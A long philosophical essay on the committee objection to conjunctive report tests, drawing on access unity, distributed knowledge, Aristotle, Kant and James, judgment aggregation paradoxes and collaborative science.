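# Joint answers without a joint subject: the committee objection to conjunctive report tests

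## What a conjunctive report test measures, and the objection to it

A conjunctive report test checks whether two pieces of information are available together to one subject. For example, a tester shows someone a red card, plays a high tone and asks what happened. If the answer is "a red card and a high tone", the tester concludes that a single subject had access to both. The test bears on an old problem in the philosophy of mind, which Hurley (1994) describes as distinguishing mental states that are together within one consciousness from states that belong to separate ones. The experiences of seeing a friend's face and hearing one's own voice are together when one person has both at once, but not when one person sees the face and another hears the voice.

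The committee objection is that a group can give the same joint answer even if no member holds both contents. A "committee" here is any system that assembles its output from parts that each hold only some of the contents. The parts may be people, halves of a brain, or computer programs. The strength of the objection depends on what "access" means and what the test rules out.

### Access to one content, and to two

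The idea of access comes from *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, in which the philosopher Block (1995) argued that "consciousness" covers at least two things. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, and a state has it when there is something it is like to be in that state. A state is access-conscious when its content is available as a premise in reasoning, to guide action rationally and to guide speech. Block gave speech the least weight of the three because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, though he thought reportability was often the best practical guide to access consciousness.

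Access in this sense requires more than influencing behaviour. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet some guess reliably whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal. Block does not count such guesses as access, since the patient cannot reason from the information or act on it without prompting. He also defines access relative to a system. A content is access-conscious because of what a representation of it does within that system. A claim about access therefore needs to specify whose reasoning and whose action the content is ready to guide.

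In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) extended the idea to pairs of mental states. Two states with contents P and Q are access-unified if the conjunction P∧Q ("P and Q") is itself available for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. Someone who sees a book and feels a pain can mention both together, and can look in the book for a remedy for the pain. The conjunction only has to be available, even if the subject never uses it. In this report, "joint access" means this availability, and a "joint holder" is any individual that has it.

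The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025) describes access unity slightly differently, as contents being accessible to the same consuming systems. A consumer is a process that uses a content, such as speech or planning. This wording helpfully focuses on where the contents go. If a card's colour reaches one planner and its shape reaches another, no consumer has both contents, even though each content has a consumer.

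Phenomenal unity is a separate relation. Two experiences are phenomenally unified when there is something it is like to have them together, beyond what it is like to have each. For Bayne and Chalmers, this means that a single encompassing experience includes both. The two kinds of unity usually go together in ordinary life, but neither is defined in terms of the other. We can describe a being with no experience whose information is jointly accessible, or a person who experiences a whole scene but can access only a few of its contents at a time. A report test bears directly on access, so drawing a conclusion about experience from it requires a further premise connecting the two. Philosophers disagree about which premise is right.

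### How the test works

Suppose a tester has cards in four colours and four shapes, in every combination, so that a card's colour does not indicate its shape. On each trial she shows one card, asks for a single answer that states both properties, and gives credit only if both are right. A system that guesses both will succeed about once in sixteen trials, and one that detects the colour but guesses the shape will succeed about once in four. If the score is 95%, she can rule out both explanations.

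The first inference is that both contents reached the answer, and the arithmetic supports it well. The second is that both contents were available to one subject, which gave the answer because it had them. The second inference also extends from report to reasoning and the control of action, since the definition of joint access requires all three. In an ordinary person that extension is modest, because someone who can say "red square" can normally also sort the card into the right pile.

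### Ann, Ben and the form

Two people can also take the test together. Ann looks through a frosted pane that shows her the card's colour but not its outline. Ben sees only the card's black silhouette. They share a printed form with one box for colour and another for shape, and neither sees what the other writes. Ann writes "red", Ben writes "square", and the form reads "red square".

The answer is correct, and Ann and Ben can keep answering correctly even though Ann never learns the shape and Ben never learns the colour. Even the grammar that ascribes both properties to one thing comes from whoever designed the form and put the boxes side by side. The first individual to have the conjunction is whoever reads the form, probably the tester. William James made a similar point in 1890 with twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence.

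Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. A system passes a conjunctive report test when its answers correctly state both P and Q.
2. A committee can produce such answers when one member has access only to P, another has access only to Q, and a fixed procedure puts their contributions into one output.
3. In such a committee, no member has access to P∧Q.
4. Putting the contributions into one output does not by itself give the committee as a whole access to P∧Q.
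5. So a system can pass the test although no single subject, neither a member nor the whole, has joint access.

Conclusion: passing the test does not establish that one subject has joint access.

Premises 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, since Ann and Ben satisfy them. Premise 4 is more open to philosophical dispute. It looks right for the form, because the form lies on the table and nothing the pair later infers or does depends on the colour and shape together. It would look less secure if the conjunction affected what the pair did next.

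The argument above establishes the weak form of the objection, that success does not prove there is one subject with joint access. It does not establish the strong form that people often state alongside it, that success is no evidence of one subject at all. A single possible case of success without a joint holder shows that success is not proof. But success can still be evidence even if there are some false positives, just as a positive result on a medical test is still some evidence of disease even if the test sometimes flags healthy people.

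### The weak form in epistemic logic

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, shows where the inference to one subject fails. An agent knows a proposition when it is true in every situation the agent cannot rule out. Let p be "the card is red" and q be "the card is square". Suppose the pack has only two colours and two shapes, and the actual card is a red square.

| Possible card | Can Ann rule it out? | Can Ben rule it out? | Can at least one of them? |
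|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | No | No | No |
| Red circle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Green square | Yes | No | Yes |
| Green circle | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ann is left with two cards, both red, so she knows p. One of them is a circle, so she does not know q, and she does not know p∧q. Ben's position is the mirror image. The last column gives what logicians call distributed knowledge. On the most common definition, as Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, explain, a group has distributed knowledge of a proposition when it is true in every situation that no member can rule out. Only the red square survives. Writing K for what an individual knows and D for what the group has as distributed knowledge, the whole case is:

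K(Ann) p, K(Ben) q, D(Ann, Ben) p∧q, but neither K(Ann) p∧q nor K(Ben) p∧q.

The result does not depend on the cards. If any member knows something, the group has distributed knowledge of it, a fact that *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) describes as well known. This gives D p and D q, and because distributed knowledge is closed under conjunction, D(p∧q) follows. *Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names* (2021) explains why for groups whose members share a name. If one subgroup can work out p and another can work out q, the merged subgroups can work out both. The paper contrasts this with "someone of that name knows", which is not closed under conjunction. Somebody in the room knows the colour and somebody knows the shape, but it does not follow that somebody knows both. A tester who infers a joint holder from the answer "red square" assumes that the person who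 knows the colour also knows the shape.

Choosing another definition doesn't help either. Galimullin and Kuijer describe a rival on which a group has distributed knowledge of whatever follows from the propositions its members know. Since p and q entail p∧q, Ann and Ben still have distributed knowledge of p∧q.

Distributed knowledge requires much less than access. It is what the members of a group could learn if they combined their information, whether or not they ever do. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of a textbook on reasoning about knowledge, compares it to what a "wise man" would know if he had everything that each member knows, but no such man has to exist. The chapter ascribes knowledge from outside, even to wires, and does not require that an agent be able to answer questions using that knowledge. A group can therefore have distributed knowledge of p∧q even if nobody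 can reason from p∧q or act on it.

### The strong form and the likelihood ratio

The strong form needs a claim about probabilities. One hypothesis is that the answers come from one subject with joint access, and the other is that they come from a committee without a joint holder. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result on the first hypothesis divided by its probability on the second. By the philosopher Ian Hacking's law of likelihood, which *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) paraphrases, data support the first hypothesis over the second when this ratio exceeds 1. By Bayes's theorem, the odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

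Suppose a single subject passes a trial 95% of the time, and so does a committee like Ann and Ben. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.95, which is 1, so a pass leaves the tester's odds unchanged. If she began at 999 to 1 in favour of a single subject, she ends at 999 to 1, and may mistakenly think the test confirmed what she already believed. More trials do not help, because each pass multiplies the odds by 1.

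The strong form is then correct, but only for committees that perform as well as a single subject. Ann might still be writing about one card when Ben has moved on to the next. If such mistakes mean that they pass only 60% of trials, the likelihood ratio for one success is about 1.6, which raises the probability of a single subject from 50% to roughly 61%. Ten successes in a row, if the trials are independent, would raise the odds to about 100 to 1. Success can therefore be evidence against a committee only if the committee is badly coordinated, and anyone who wants to defeat the test can improve the coordination.

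The test does very well against a different hypothesis, that the system picks up the colour and guesses among four shapes. Such a system passes a little under a quarter of the time, so each success favours joint access over that hypothesis by about 4 to 1, and ten in a row favour it by about a million to 1. The test is therefore a good way to find out whether both contents got into the answer, but it does not compare one subject with two well-organised ones.

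This is why the test seems sound when an ordinary person takes it. We assume before the test begins that the person is a single subject, because long experience with human beings has shown that they can generally act on what they see and hear together. That assumption is weaker even for some people, such as patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. For an artificial system, we may have little comparable evidence. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that "the AI" may refer to one or more models working with memory systems, schedulers and tools, and that the apparent unity may belong mainly to the interface. One text box and one reply alone give a user no more reason to assume a single subject than Ann and Ben's form gives its reader.

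### Three places the conjunction might be

If a joint answer doesn't settle who has the conjunction, we have to look at how the system produced the answer. Small changes to the story of Ann and Ben illustrate the three possibilities.

In the original story, each committee member writes without seeing the other's box, so neither knows what both boxes contain. The contents are combined on paper and by the reader, who is not on the committee.

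One member becomes a joint holder if Ann fills in her box first and hands the form to Ben, who reads "red", looks at his silhouette and writes "square". Ben can now reason about red squares, remember seeing the form for one, and put the card in the right pile, though Ann still cannot. The pair still gathers information as a committee, but the test has correctly detected a subject with joint access, which is Ben rather than the pair.

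The pair as a whole is a joint holder if the conjunction is available to it for its own reasoning and action but is available to neither member. Suppose Ann holds down a lever whenever she sees red, Ben holds down another whenever he sees a square, and a gate opens only when both levers are down. The gate responds to red squares, and neither Ann nor Ben can tell when it does. The larger system therefore uses the conjunction, but only in one fixed way. Block's definition requires a content that is ready for use as a premise in reasoning generally. The gate falls far short of that, and whether any group could meet the requirement without some member also meeting it is a substantial question.

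The answer is "red square" in all three versions, letter for letter.

### Why failure is ambiguous too

An experiment on human vision suggests that the test is also unreliable in the other direction, since a system that cannot report two contents together may still have a single subject who has both. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, showed five observers arrays of letters and numbers for a twentieth of a second. The largest arrays had three rows of four. When he asked for everything, observers got an average of 4.3 of the twelve symbols right. In other trials he asked for just one row, which he indicated with a high, middle or low tone as the flash ended, so observers could not know in advance which row to read.

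Observers then reported about three of the four symbols in whichever row the tone indicated. Because the choice of row was random, Sperling treated each row as a sample of the whole array and estimated that about 9.1 of the twelve symbols were available at that moment. When the tone came one second late, accuracy fell to 38%, close to observers' accuracy when they had to report the full array. Bayne and Chalmers quote somewhat higher figures, 3.3 of four for a row and 4.5 of twelve for the whole. In Sperling's own data, the row score was 3.3 when the tone sounded just before the flash.

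Bayne and Chalmers read the experiment as a failure of access unity within one person. Let P be the contents of the top row and Q the contents of the middle row. The observer can report P if asked for P and Q if asked for Q, but can't report both because together they contain eight symbols and the observer can report only four or five. So P and Q are each accessible, but their conjunction is not. Bayne and Chalmers allow that the observer may instead have the conjunction briefly and lose it while reporting, but they argue that a system with such an access bottleneck is coherent whichever reading fits these observers. They also see no reason to think that the observer's experience of the array splits into separate rows.

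A failed joint report is therefore as consistent with one subject that has a narrow channel as with two subjects that have no channel between them. The test can even score a group above a single subject. If three people each watched one row of Sperling's display and did as well as his observers did when the tone came just before the flash, together they would report nearly ten of the twelve symbols, more than twice as many as one observer reported alone.

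## A sentence divided among twelve people

Ann and Ben's form belongs to a family of thought experiments that goes back to Aristotle. In each, a philosopher divides the parts of a thought among several people and points out that nobody has the whole thought. Aristotle, Kant and James drew different conclusions from this, and Kant presented his version mainly to show what does not follow from it.

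### Aristotle on telling sweet from white

We tell white from black by sight and sweet from bitter by taste. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle asked how we tell white from sweet, and answered that both qualities must be present to a single thing. If two separate senses could tell them apart, he argued, the difference would be apparent even if I perceived the sweet thing and you perceived the white one. It would not be, so whatever says, perceives or thinks that the two differ must be a single thing.

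Aristotle added a condition about time. Someone who asserts a difference usually means that the things differ now, so both must be present at the same moment. Ann and Ben's form does not require this. Ann could fill in her box on Monday and Ben his on Tuesday, and the form would still give the right answer on Wednesday.

A comparison is also harder to divide than a conjunction. Ann can write a colour in her box and Ben a shape in his, but neither can write whether their own object resembles the other's. The philosopher Franz Brentano made this point in a passage that William James quoted in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Brentano wrote that a blind man and a deaf man cannot compare colours with sounds by pooling their senses, even if they live together permanently or are conjoined twins.

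Aristotle infers a single perceiver from a perceived difference, but a tester starts with an answer and does not yet know whether anyone perceived what it describes.

### Kant on the words of a verse

The verse in Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) belongs to an argument that Kant goes on to criticise. Its supporters hoped to prove from the thought "I think" alone that the soul is a simple substance, meaning one without parts. Kant considered it the most powerful argument of its kind and called it the "Achilles". It runs roughly as follows.

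1. When a thing made of parts acts, its action consists of the actions of its parts.
2. This is possible for an external effect. The motion of a body, for example, is the combined motion of its parts.
3. If a thing made of parts had a thought, each part would have a piece of the thought, and only all the parts together would contain the whole.
4. Pieces of a thought that belong to different beings, such as the single words of a verse, never make up a whole thought.

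Conclusion: only a simple substance can think.

Kant did not accept the conclusion. The argument assumes that many ideas can form one thought only if they belong to an absolutely single subject, and he held that nobody can prove this. It isn't true by definition, because the unity of a complex thought is collective and, as far as the concepts go, could come from several substances acting together, just as the motion of a body comes from the motion of its parts. Pure reason can't establish the assumption in any other way, and neither can experience, since experience never shows that something is necessary.

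Kant traced the argument's appeal to the word "I". To picture a thinking being, I put myself in its place and bring my own "I" with me. This "I" cannot be spread over many subjects, even if a thought could be. But the word's simplicity doesn't show whether the thing it refers to has parts. Kannisto (2017), in *Why There Can Be No Future Achilles*, finds that every such proof rests on confusing the thought of a soul with a soul that exists.

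The warning applies to joint reports in the first person. Suppose the designer of Ann and Ben's form prints "I saw a" in front of the two boxes. The completed form reads "I saw a red square". The sentence has one grammatical subject, but neither Ann nor Ben knows that it is true.

Kant's criticism is compatible with the committee objection's fourth premise, that combining contributions into one output does not by itself give the committee joint access. But it blocks the stronger claim that nothing made of cooperating parts could ever have joint access.

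In a later passage, on personal identity, Kant imagined substances passing their states along a chain. Just as an elastic ball can give all its motion to another ball it strikes, one substance might pass its state to a second, together with the consciousness of that state. The second might pass both its own state and the inherited one to a third, and so on. The last substance would be conscious of all the earlier states as its own, although no single person had been present throughout. This resembles the version of the story in which Ben reads Ann's entry before adding his own, except that Ben knows where the colour came from. The last substance in Kant's chain would sincerely say that it had been there from the start. So a report can come from a genuine joint holder and still be wrong about who gathered the information.

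### James on twelve men and twelve words

James was arguing against the "mind-stuff" theory, which holds that complex mental states consist of simpler ones added together. He imagined telling each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. Whether the men stand in a row or crowd together, and however hard each thinks of his word, James wrote, "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence."

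James compared the theory's mistake to the belief that a² + b² equals (a + b)². If a is 3 and b is 4, the separate squares add up to 25, but the square of the sum is 49. The missing 24 is 2ab, a term that depends on both numbers. In the same way, he argued, an idea of a and an idea of b do not make an idea of a and b together. Whoever has the combined idea knows both things, but the theory assumes that neither separate idea includes any awareness of the other.

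This shows that the thought of the sentence is not identical to the twelve thoughts of its words, but not that the twelve thoughts could never give rise to a thirteenth. James allowed in a footnote that a higher state may emerge when lower ones come together, and added that this does in fact happen. He claimed that such a state would be something new, so if a hundred feelings produced a consciousness of the group, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling.

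James's confidence that the twelve men produce no consciousness of the whole sentence therefore needs separate support. He compared such a consciousness to "public opinion" and the "spirit of the age", which he thought everyone recognises as figures of speech. His conclusion is easy to accept for these men, who never talk to each other, but it would be less obvious if they did.

James later changed his mind about part of this. In *The Compounding of Consciousness*, a lecture he gave in 1908 and published in 1909, he repeated that twelve thoughts of single words are not the same as one thought of the sentence. But he now found the consequences intolerable, because they left every experience cut off from every other. He saw three ways out: to bring back souls that combine our experiences, to admit that life is irrational, or to give up the ordinary logic of identity, which is what he did.

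That retreat matters much less for access than for experience. James's difficulty depended on the idea that an experience is exactly as it feels, so one experience cannot also be many that feel different. Joint access is defined by what a subject can do with two contents. None of the twelve men can say what the sentence means or act on it, whether or not experiences can combine.

### Who adds up the answer

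James's example of the twelve men illustrates his general principle that every combination we know of is an effect that the combined things have on something other than themselves. Muscle fibres pull together because they pull on the same tendon. Without the tendon, each fibre might contract just as hard, but there would be no joint pull. Water consists of the same hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new arrangement, and its new properties are the effects of that arrangement on other things, such as our sense organs. James also quoted the philosopher Josiah Royce, for whom a statue is one thing to a spectator but may be a mere collection of particles to an ant crawling over it. A sum therefore exists either for a bystander who takes in the units together, or as an effect on something outside them.

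The tester who reads Ann and Ben's form takes in both words together, so for her there is a single answer. If the forms went only to a clerk who counted the colours and then shredded the paper, the conjunction would never exist for anyone. The conjunction could also exist as an effect, for example if a machine read both boxes and moved the card to a tray reserved for red squares. But the tester and the machine are both outside the committee. A tester who infers a single mind from the single answer may be crediting Ann and Ben with a unity that came from her own reading.

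By contrast, when one person sees a red square and says so in an empty room, she can still remember it, look for another one or wonder why it was there. Her memory and planning play the role of the tendon, since both contents, red and square, act on them. The "something else" in James's principle can thus be inside the person. It can also be inside a committee if, for example, Ben reads Ann's entry and becomes a bystander to her half of their answer.

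The principle cannot settle every case, because James exempted minds. In *The Compounding of Consciousness* he held that physical wholes exist only for an onlooker, whereas mental wholes exist for themselves. So we would need to know whether a system has a mind before we could tell whether its unity depends on an onlooker. The bystander point explains how an answer can look unified when its source is not, but it cannot show that a particular source lacks unity.

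### A lamp that signals a difference

Aristotle's premise was that whatever says two things are different must be one. An ordinary lighting circuit puts it to the test.

Ann and Ben now each have a card, either red or green, and neither can see the other's. Each also has a wall switch, which they set to "up" for red and "down" for green. The two switches control one lamp, like the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase. Two wires run between the switches. Each switch connects to one wire at a time, and current flows only when both connect to the same wire. The electrician has crossed the wires, so "up" on Ann's switch and "down" on Ben's select the same wire, and the lamp lights exactly when the switch positions differ.

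| Ann's card | Ben's card | Ann's switch | Ben's switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Up | Up | Off |
| Red | Green | Up | Down | On |
| Green | Red | Down | Up | On |
| Green | Green | Down | Down | Off |

Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or". The lamp has to be in another room, because if Ann could see it, she could work out Ben's card from her own. For example, if she has red and the lamp is on, he must have green. Without seeing the lamp, she learns nothing about his card. If the cards are independent and each is equally likely to be red or green, the lamp is on half the time, whichever card Ann has.

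Someone watching the lamp learns whether the cards differ, but not the colour of either card. In this respect the lamp goes further than the form, whose reader learns both contents. Ann and Ben have distributed knowledge of both colours, and the signal is right every time even though no individual knows both.

The circuit isn't a joint holder either. Its two switch positions only determine whether one lamp is on, and nothing in it can report the colours or reason from them. Adding more lamps would not change this much. Two cards with two possible colours each give four combinations, which can be sorted into "yes" and "no" in 2⁴ = 16 ways. If an electrician installed a lamp for each of the 16, the lamps would show the correct answer to every yes-or-no question about the two colours, including whether Ann's card is red and Ben's is green. But if the players introduced a rule that red beats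 green only on Tuesdays, the circuit could not apply it until someone rewired it. Like the gate that Ann and Ben opened with their levers, the lamps have only a fixed list of responses, which is not enough for joint access.

A defender of Aristotle could object that a lamp doesn't say anything. People say that the cards differ, and they use the lamp as evidence. This reading is reasonable, since Aristotle was writing about perceiving and thinking, and it means the lamp is no counterexample. But it also makes the premise much less useful to a tester. Before she could apply the premise to an answer, she would need to know that the system had asserted the answer in the relevant sense and had not merely produced it as the circuit produces light, which is a large part of what she hoped to find out.

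On either reading, if a signal tracks the difference between two contents and the system has no other source for the answer, both contents must still causally affect a single thing. In the circuit, that thing is the current's path through both switches. If each switch had its own lamp instead, the difference would exist only for someone who looked at both lamps.

A version of Aristotle's condition about time still applies too. If Ben sets his switch for the next card while Ann's is still set for the last one, the lamp compares the wrong pair. A more elaborate circuit could store an earlier position, but it would still have to hold that position when the later one arrived. Unlike the words "red square" on a form, a reliable comparison is therefore good evidence that two contents came together before the answer reached its reader, but it does not show that they came together in a subject.

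### The same argument against machine minds

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Unity of Consciousness*, the philosopher Vallicella uses the divided thought to argue that computers cannot be conscious. Tom, Dick and Harry can share the work of loading a truck, he writes, but they cannot share the hearing of a melody or the understanding of a sentence. If one man hears "do", another "re" and a third "mi", nobody hears the tune. Even if one man hears all three notes in succession, his hearing of the last must retain the earlier ones, because a melody involves the intervals between its notes. Likewise, to hear C, E and G as a major chord, a listener must be aware of how the notes are related.

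Vallicella then applies the point to matter. Someone sitting by a fire sees flames, feels heat, smells smoke and hears the logs crackle, all in one consciousness. He argues that no piece of the brain can unify these experiences, because every piece, however small, has parts outside one another, while the consciousness is a simple unity. He concludes that no material system, and therefore no AI system, can be conscious.

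The obvious reply is that the argument applies to neurons as much as to computer chips. Presumably no single neuron hears a melody, so by this reasoning a brain is no more a single subject than a large group of people is. Finding one special cell where everything comes together wouldn't help. James pointed out that a cell is no more a unit than the brain is, since it consists of molecules, which consist of atoms.

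Vallicella accepts that his argument covers brains, so the reply doesn't show that he contradicts himself, but it does show that his argument gives no reason to treat machines differently from people. If neurons acting together are enough for someone to hear a melody, then a whole can have what none of its parts has, and the argument fails for machines as well. If people also need something immaterial, we would have to ask whether a machine could have that too. Cutter argues in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* that it might. He thinks we should give at least a middling probability to some future AI systems having souls, supposing that humans have immaterial souls and that we eventually build artificial general intelligence. One of his arguments rests on the conjecture that a soul is present whenever a physical system has the right structure to work with one.

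Kant's criticism applies here too. Vallicella stops short of claiming that there is a soul substance, but he still infers from a unified experience that nothing with parts could be responsible for it, a step Kant held nobody could prove. Vallicella himself asks whether he has gone too far, and mentions the possibility that consciousness emerges from matter. He settles for the weaker conclusion that it is reasonable to reject claims of AI consciousness. That conclusion may be right, since each of us knows from our own case that we hear melodies, and we have no such knowledge about a machine. But this difference in our evidence does not come from the fact that machines have parts.

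The committee objection faces the same constraint. We cannot conclude that a system lacks joint access just from the fact that none of its parts has both contents, because that is presumably also true of the neurons of a person who reports a red card and a high tone. The relevant difference between that person and the twelve men must be how the parts affect one another. Her neurons interact constantly, whereas each man could think of his word without the other eleven.

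## Human teams that reach conclusions no member holds

Unlike James's twelve men, who never spoke to one another, members of real committees argue, vote and read each other's drafts. They can still issue a joint statement that none of them would make alone, either by voting separately on each part of a conclusion or by dividing the work among specialists.

### A majority for every part and nobody for the whole

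In an example from List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious (p), the guard would work (q) and they can bear the loss of pay (r). They vote as follows:

| | p: serious danger | q: effective guard | r: bearable loss | p∧q∧r |
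|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

If the company votes on p, q and r and decides by the results, it asserts p∧q∧r and cancels the pay rise, which all three members think is a mistake.

These workers differ from Ann and Ben. Ann did not know the card's shape, whereas each worker has thought about all three propositions and rejects their conjunction. So the vote shows that a group's joint statement need not express any member's judgment, but not that the contents never came together in one person's mind. Once someone announces the result, every member can also report that the company's official position is p∧q∧r, and order the guard on that basis, while still believing that the position is false.

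With only two propositions this cannot happen, provided that everyone votes on both. Each majority contains more than half of the members, so the two majorities must share at least one person, who accepts both propositions.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for any number of propositions. Suppose there are k propositions, and more than (k−1)/k of the members accept each one. Then fewer than 1/k of the members reject any given proposition, so there are fewer rejections than members, and at least one member accepts them all. For two propositions the threshold is one half, which is ordinary majority rule. For three it is two thirds, which the workers' votes reach but do not exceed.

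The workers' pattern is possible but need not be common. Suppose each of three members judges each of three propositions correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. Each member gets all three right about 51% of the time. The majority is right about any one proposition 89.6% of the time and about all three 72% of the time, so the group does much better on a conjunctive test than its members do. For the majority to be right about all three when no member is, each member must be wrong about a different proposition. The chance that a particular member is wrong about a proposition and the other two are right is 0.128, and there are six ways to distribute the three errors, so the probability of this pattern is 6 × 0.128³, or about 1.3%. In about one in 57 cases where the majority is right about all three propositions, then, no member accepts all three of its answers.

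Longer lists of questions make the pattern much more likely. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker studied how 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County voted on the 28 propositions on California's 1990 ballot. According to the summary of their published article, *The paradox of multiple elections*, no voter was on the winning side of every proposition. This is less surprising given that 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million sets of answers.

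If people can abstain, two questions are enough for a group to reach a pair of conclusions that no member holds. In an example from Brams and colleagues, 15 voters fill two offices, and the same party wins both by 6 votes to 5 although no one voted for it in both. Six is a majority of those who voted on each office but not of all 15, so the two winning groups need not overlap. The extreme case is a body that leaves each question to its own specialist. Ann casts the only vote on colour and Ben the only vote on shape, so "red" and "square" each win by 1 to 0.

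### The discursive dilemma

Majority voting can also make a body contradict itself, even on just two propositions. Suppose one member accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and a third accepts only Q. P and Q each win by 2 to 1, but P∧Q loses by 2 to 1. Every member is consistent, yet the body accepts P, accepts Q and denies that both are true.

Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. With votes like those above, the defendant loses if the judges vote on the two issues separately and wins if they vote directly on liability. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, and they proved that it is not peculiar to majority rule. Their theorem concerns any procedure that turns the judgments of two or more people about P, Q, P∧Q and its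 negation into judgments of the group. It places three conditions on the procedure:

- Universal domain: it works for every combination of views the members might have, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: it gives every member's judgments the same weight.
- Systematicity: it settles each proposition by looking only at the members' judgments on that proposition, and it uses the same rule for all of them.

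No procedure that meets these conditions can guarantee that the group's judgments are rational. By "rational" List and Pettit mean that the group accepts exactly one of each proposition and its negation, and accepts whatever follows logically from what it accepts.

The three voters above show why, since P, Q, and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters. If every voter has equal weight and the same rule applies to every proposition, the group has to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept their opposites, including "not P" and "P and Q", which also contradict each other.

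A body that gives consistent answers must therefore relax at least one requirement, and most practical ways of doing so bring back a member who accepts everything the body accepts. If the body puts one person in charge, that person is such a member. If it waits until its members' views line up along a single left-to-right spectrum, and it has an odd number of members, majority voting reproduces the middle member's judgments. If it leaves some questions open and accepts only what passes the (k−1)/k threshold, at least one member is again guaranteed to accept everything it accepts.

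The exception is to vote only on the premises and deduce the rest, as the workers did. List remarks in *Group knowledge and group rationality* that a group using this procedure may seem to act like an agent that responds to reasons. Such a group can produce a consistent set of conclusions that no member accepts as a whole. Consistent answers are therefore not enough to show that one member holds them all, and a tester would do better to find out which procedure the group uses.

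List also describes a version in which different people judge different premises. One of his examples is a committee on air pollution. Suppose a specialist in air quality finds that the average level of fine particles in a city is above 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and a physician finds that, if the level is that high, residents have a significantly increased risk of respiratory disease. The committee then reports that residents have an increased risk. Neither specialist has grounds to say so alone, because the air-quality specialist doesn't know how the particles affect health and the physician doesn't know the particle level in the city.

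A person or a mechanism still has to draw the conclusion. If a secretary reads both findings and works out what follows, she has joint access to them, even though she judged neither question. If a template prints the warning whenever both specialists tick "yes", the committee is in the same position as Ann and Ben with their levers and gate.

### A physics paper with 99 authors

The main example in *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) is a physics article of three and a half pages with 99 authors. It reports how readily a beam of photons produces charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and that around 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through millions of pictures and measured 300,000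 interesting events to isolate 47 charm events. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analysing about a third of the data.

Nobody on the team could vouch for the whole result from personal knowledge. Many authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article. Everyone on the team was an experimentalist, so none of them could have revised physical theory if the result required it. The few people who knew the data best wrote a draft, and the team then met to argue about the analysis and presentation.

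Hardwig reduced this kind of dependence to a scheme with five people.

1. A knows m.
2. B knows n.
3. C knows that A knows m, and that if m is true, so is o.
4. D knows that B knows n, that C knows o, and that if n and o are both true, so is p.
5. E knows that D knows p.

Hardwig offered two answers to the question of who knows p and left the choice to the reader. The first is that D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it. The second is that only the community of all five knows p, so D may say "we know that p" but not "I know that p". Hardwig thought philosophers might find the second answer easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that whoever knows something must understand it and have evidence for it. He also considered denying that cooperative research produces knowledge at all, but found this unattractive.

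Whichever answer is right, D has joint access to n and o, because she inferred p from the two together, even though she took both on trust. Hardwig asks who has the justification, whereas joint access depends on what a person can do with the contents. Similarly, the evidence for the physics paper was spread over 99 people and several countries, but any author who could follow the article could read its conclusions in one sitting and reason from them. The paper is therefore a much better example of evidence that no member holds than of a conclusion that no member holds.

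De Ridder (2014), in *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge*, argues that scientific knowledge is collective because scientists depend on each other so heavily that only a collective can meet the requirement of justification. Uygun Tunc (2021), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, holds that scientists produce this knowledge collectively but that individuals can still possess it. They disagree about what knowledge requires, but both views are compatible with one person holding all the parts of a team's conclusion together.

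When a team divides its work, it is easy to overlook a member who holds the combined result. A standard example in this literature is the navigation team of the USS Palau, a US Navy ship, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied. According to Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, the crew as a whole knows where the ship is, although no member does. But Faulkner (2022), in *Collective and extended knowledge*, examines each step of the procedure and finds several people who know. Every three minutes, sailors on deck take bearings on landmarks, and a plotter draws the resulting lines on a chart, fixes the ship's position and checks it against the measured depth. The head of navigation then knows the position and tells the captain. One bearing places the ship only somewhere along a line, so the plotter has to combine several. On Faulkner's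 account, one person therefore receives all the bearings, even though the crew divides the work of taking them.

### Understanding a conclusion, repeating it, or neither

E's position is less clear than D's. Hardwig imagines an eminent physicist telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle. Hardwig can confirm that the physicist's credentials are excellent, but he has no idea what a quark is or what makes a particle fundamental. He can repeat the sentence, name his source, and even bet on it, but he could not use it to predict the result of an experiment or notice that another claim conflicts with it.

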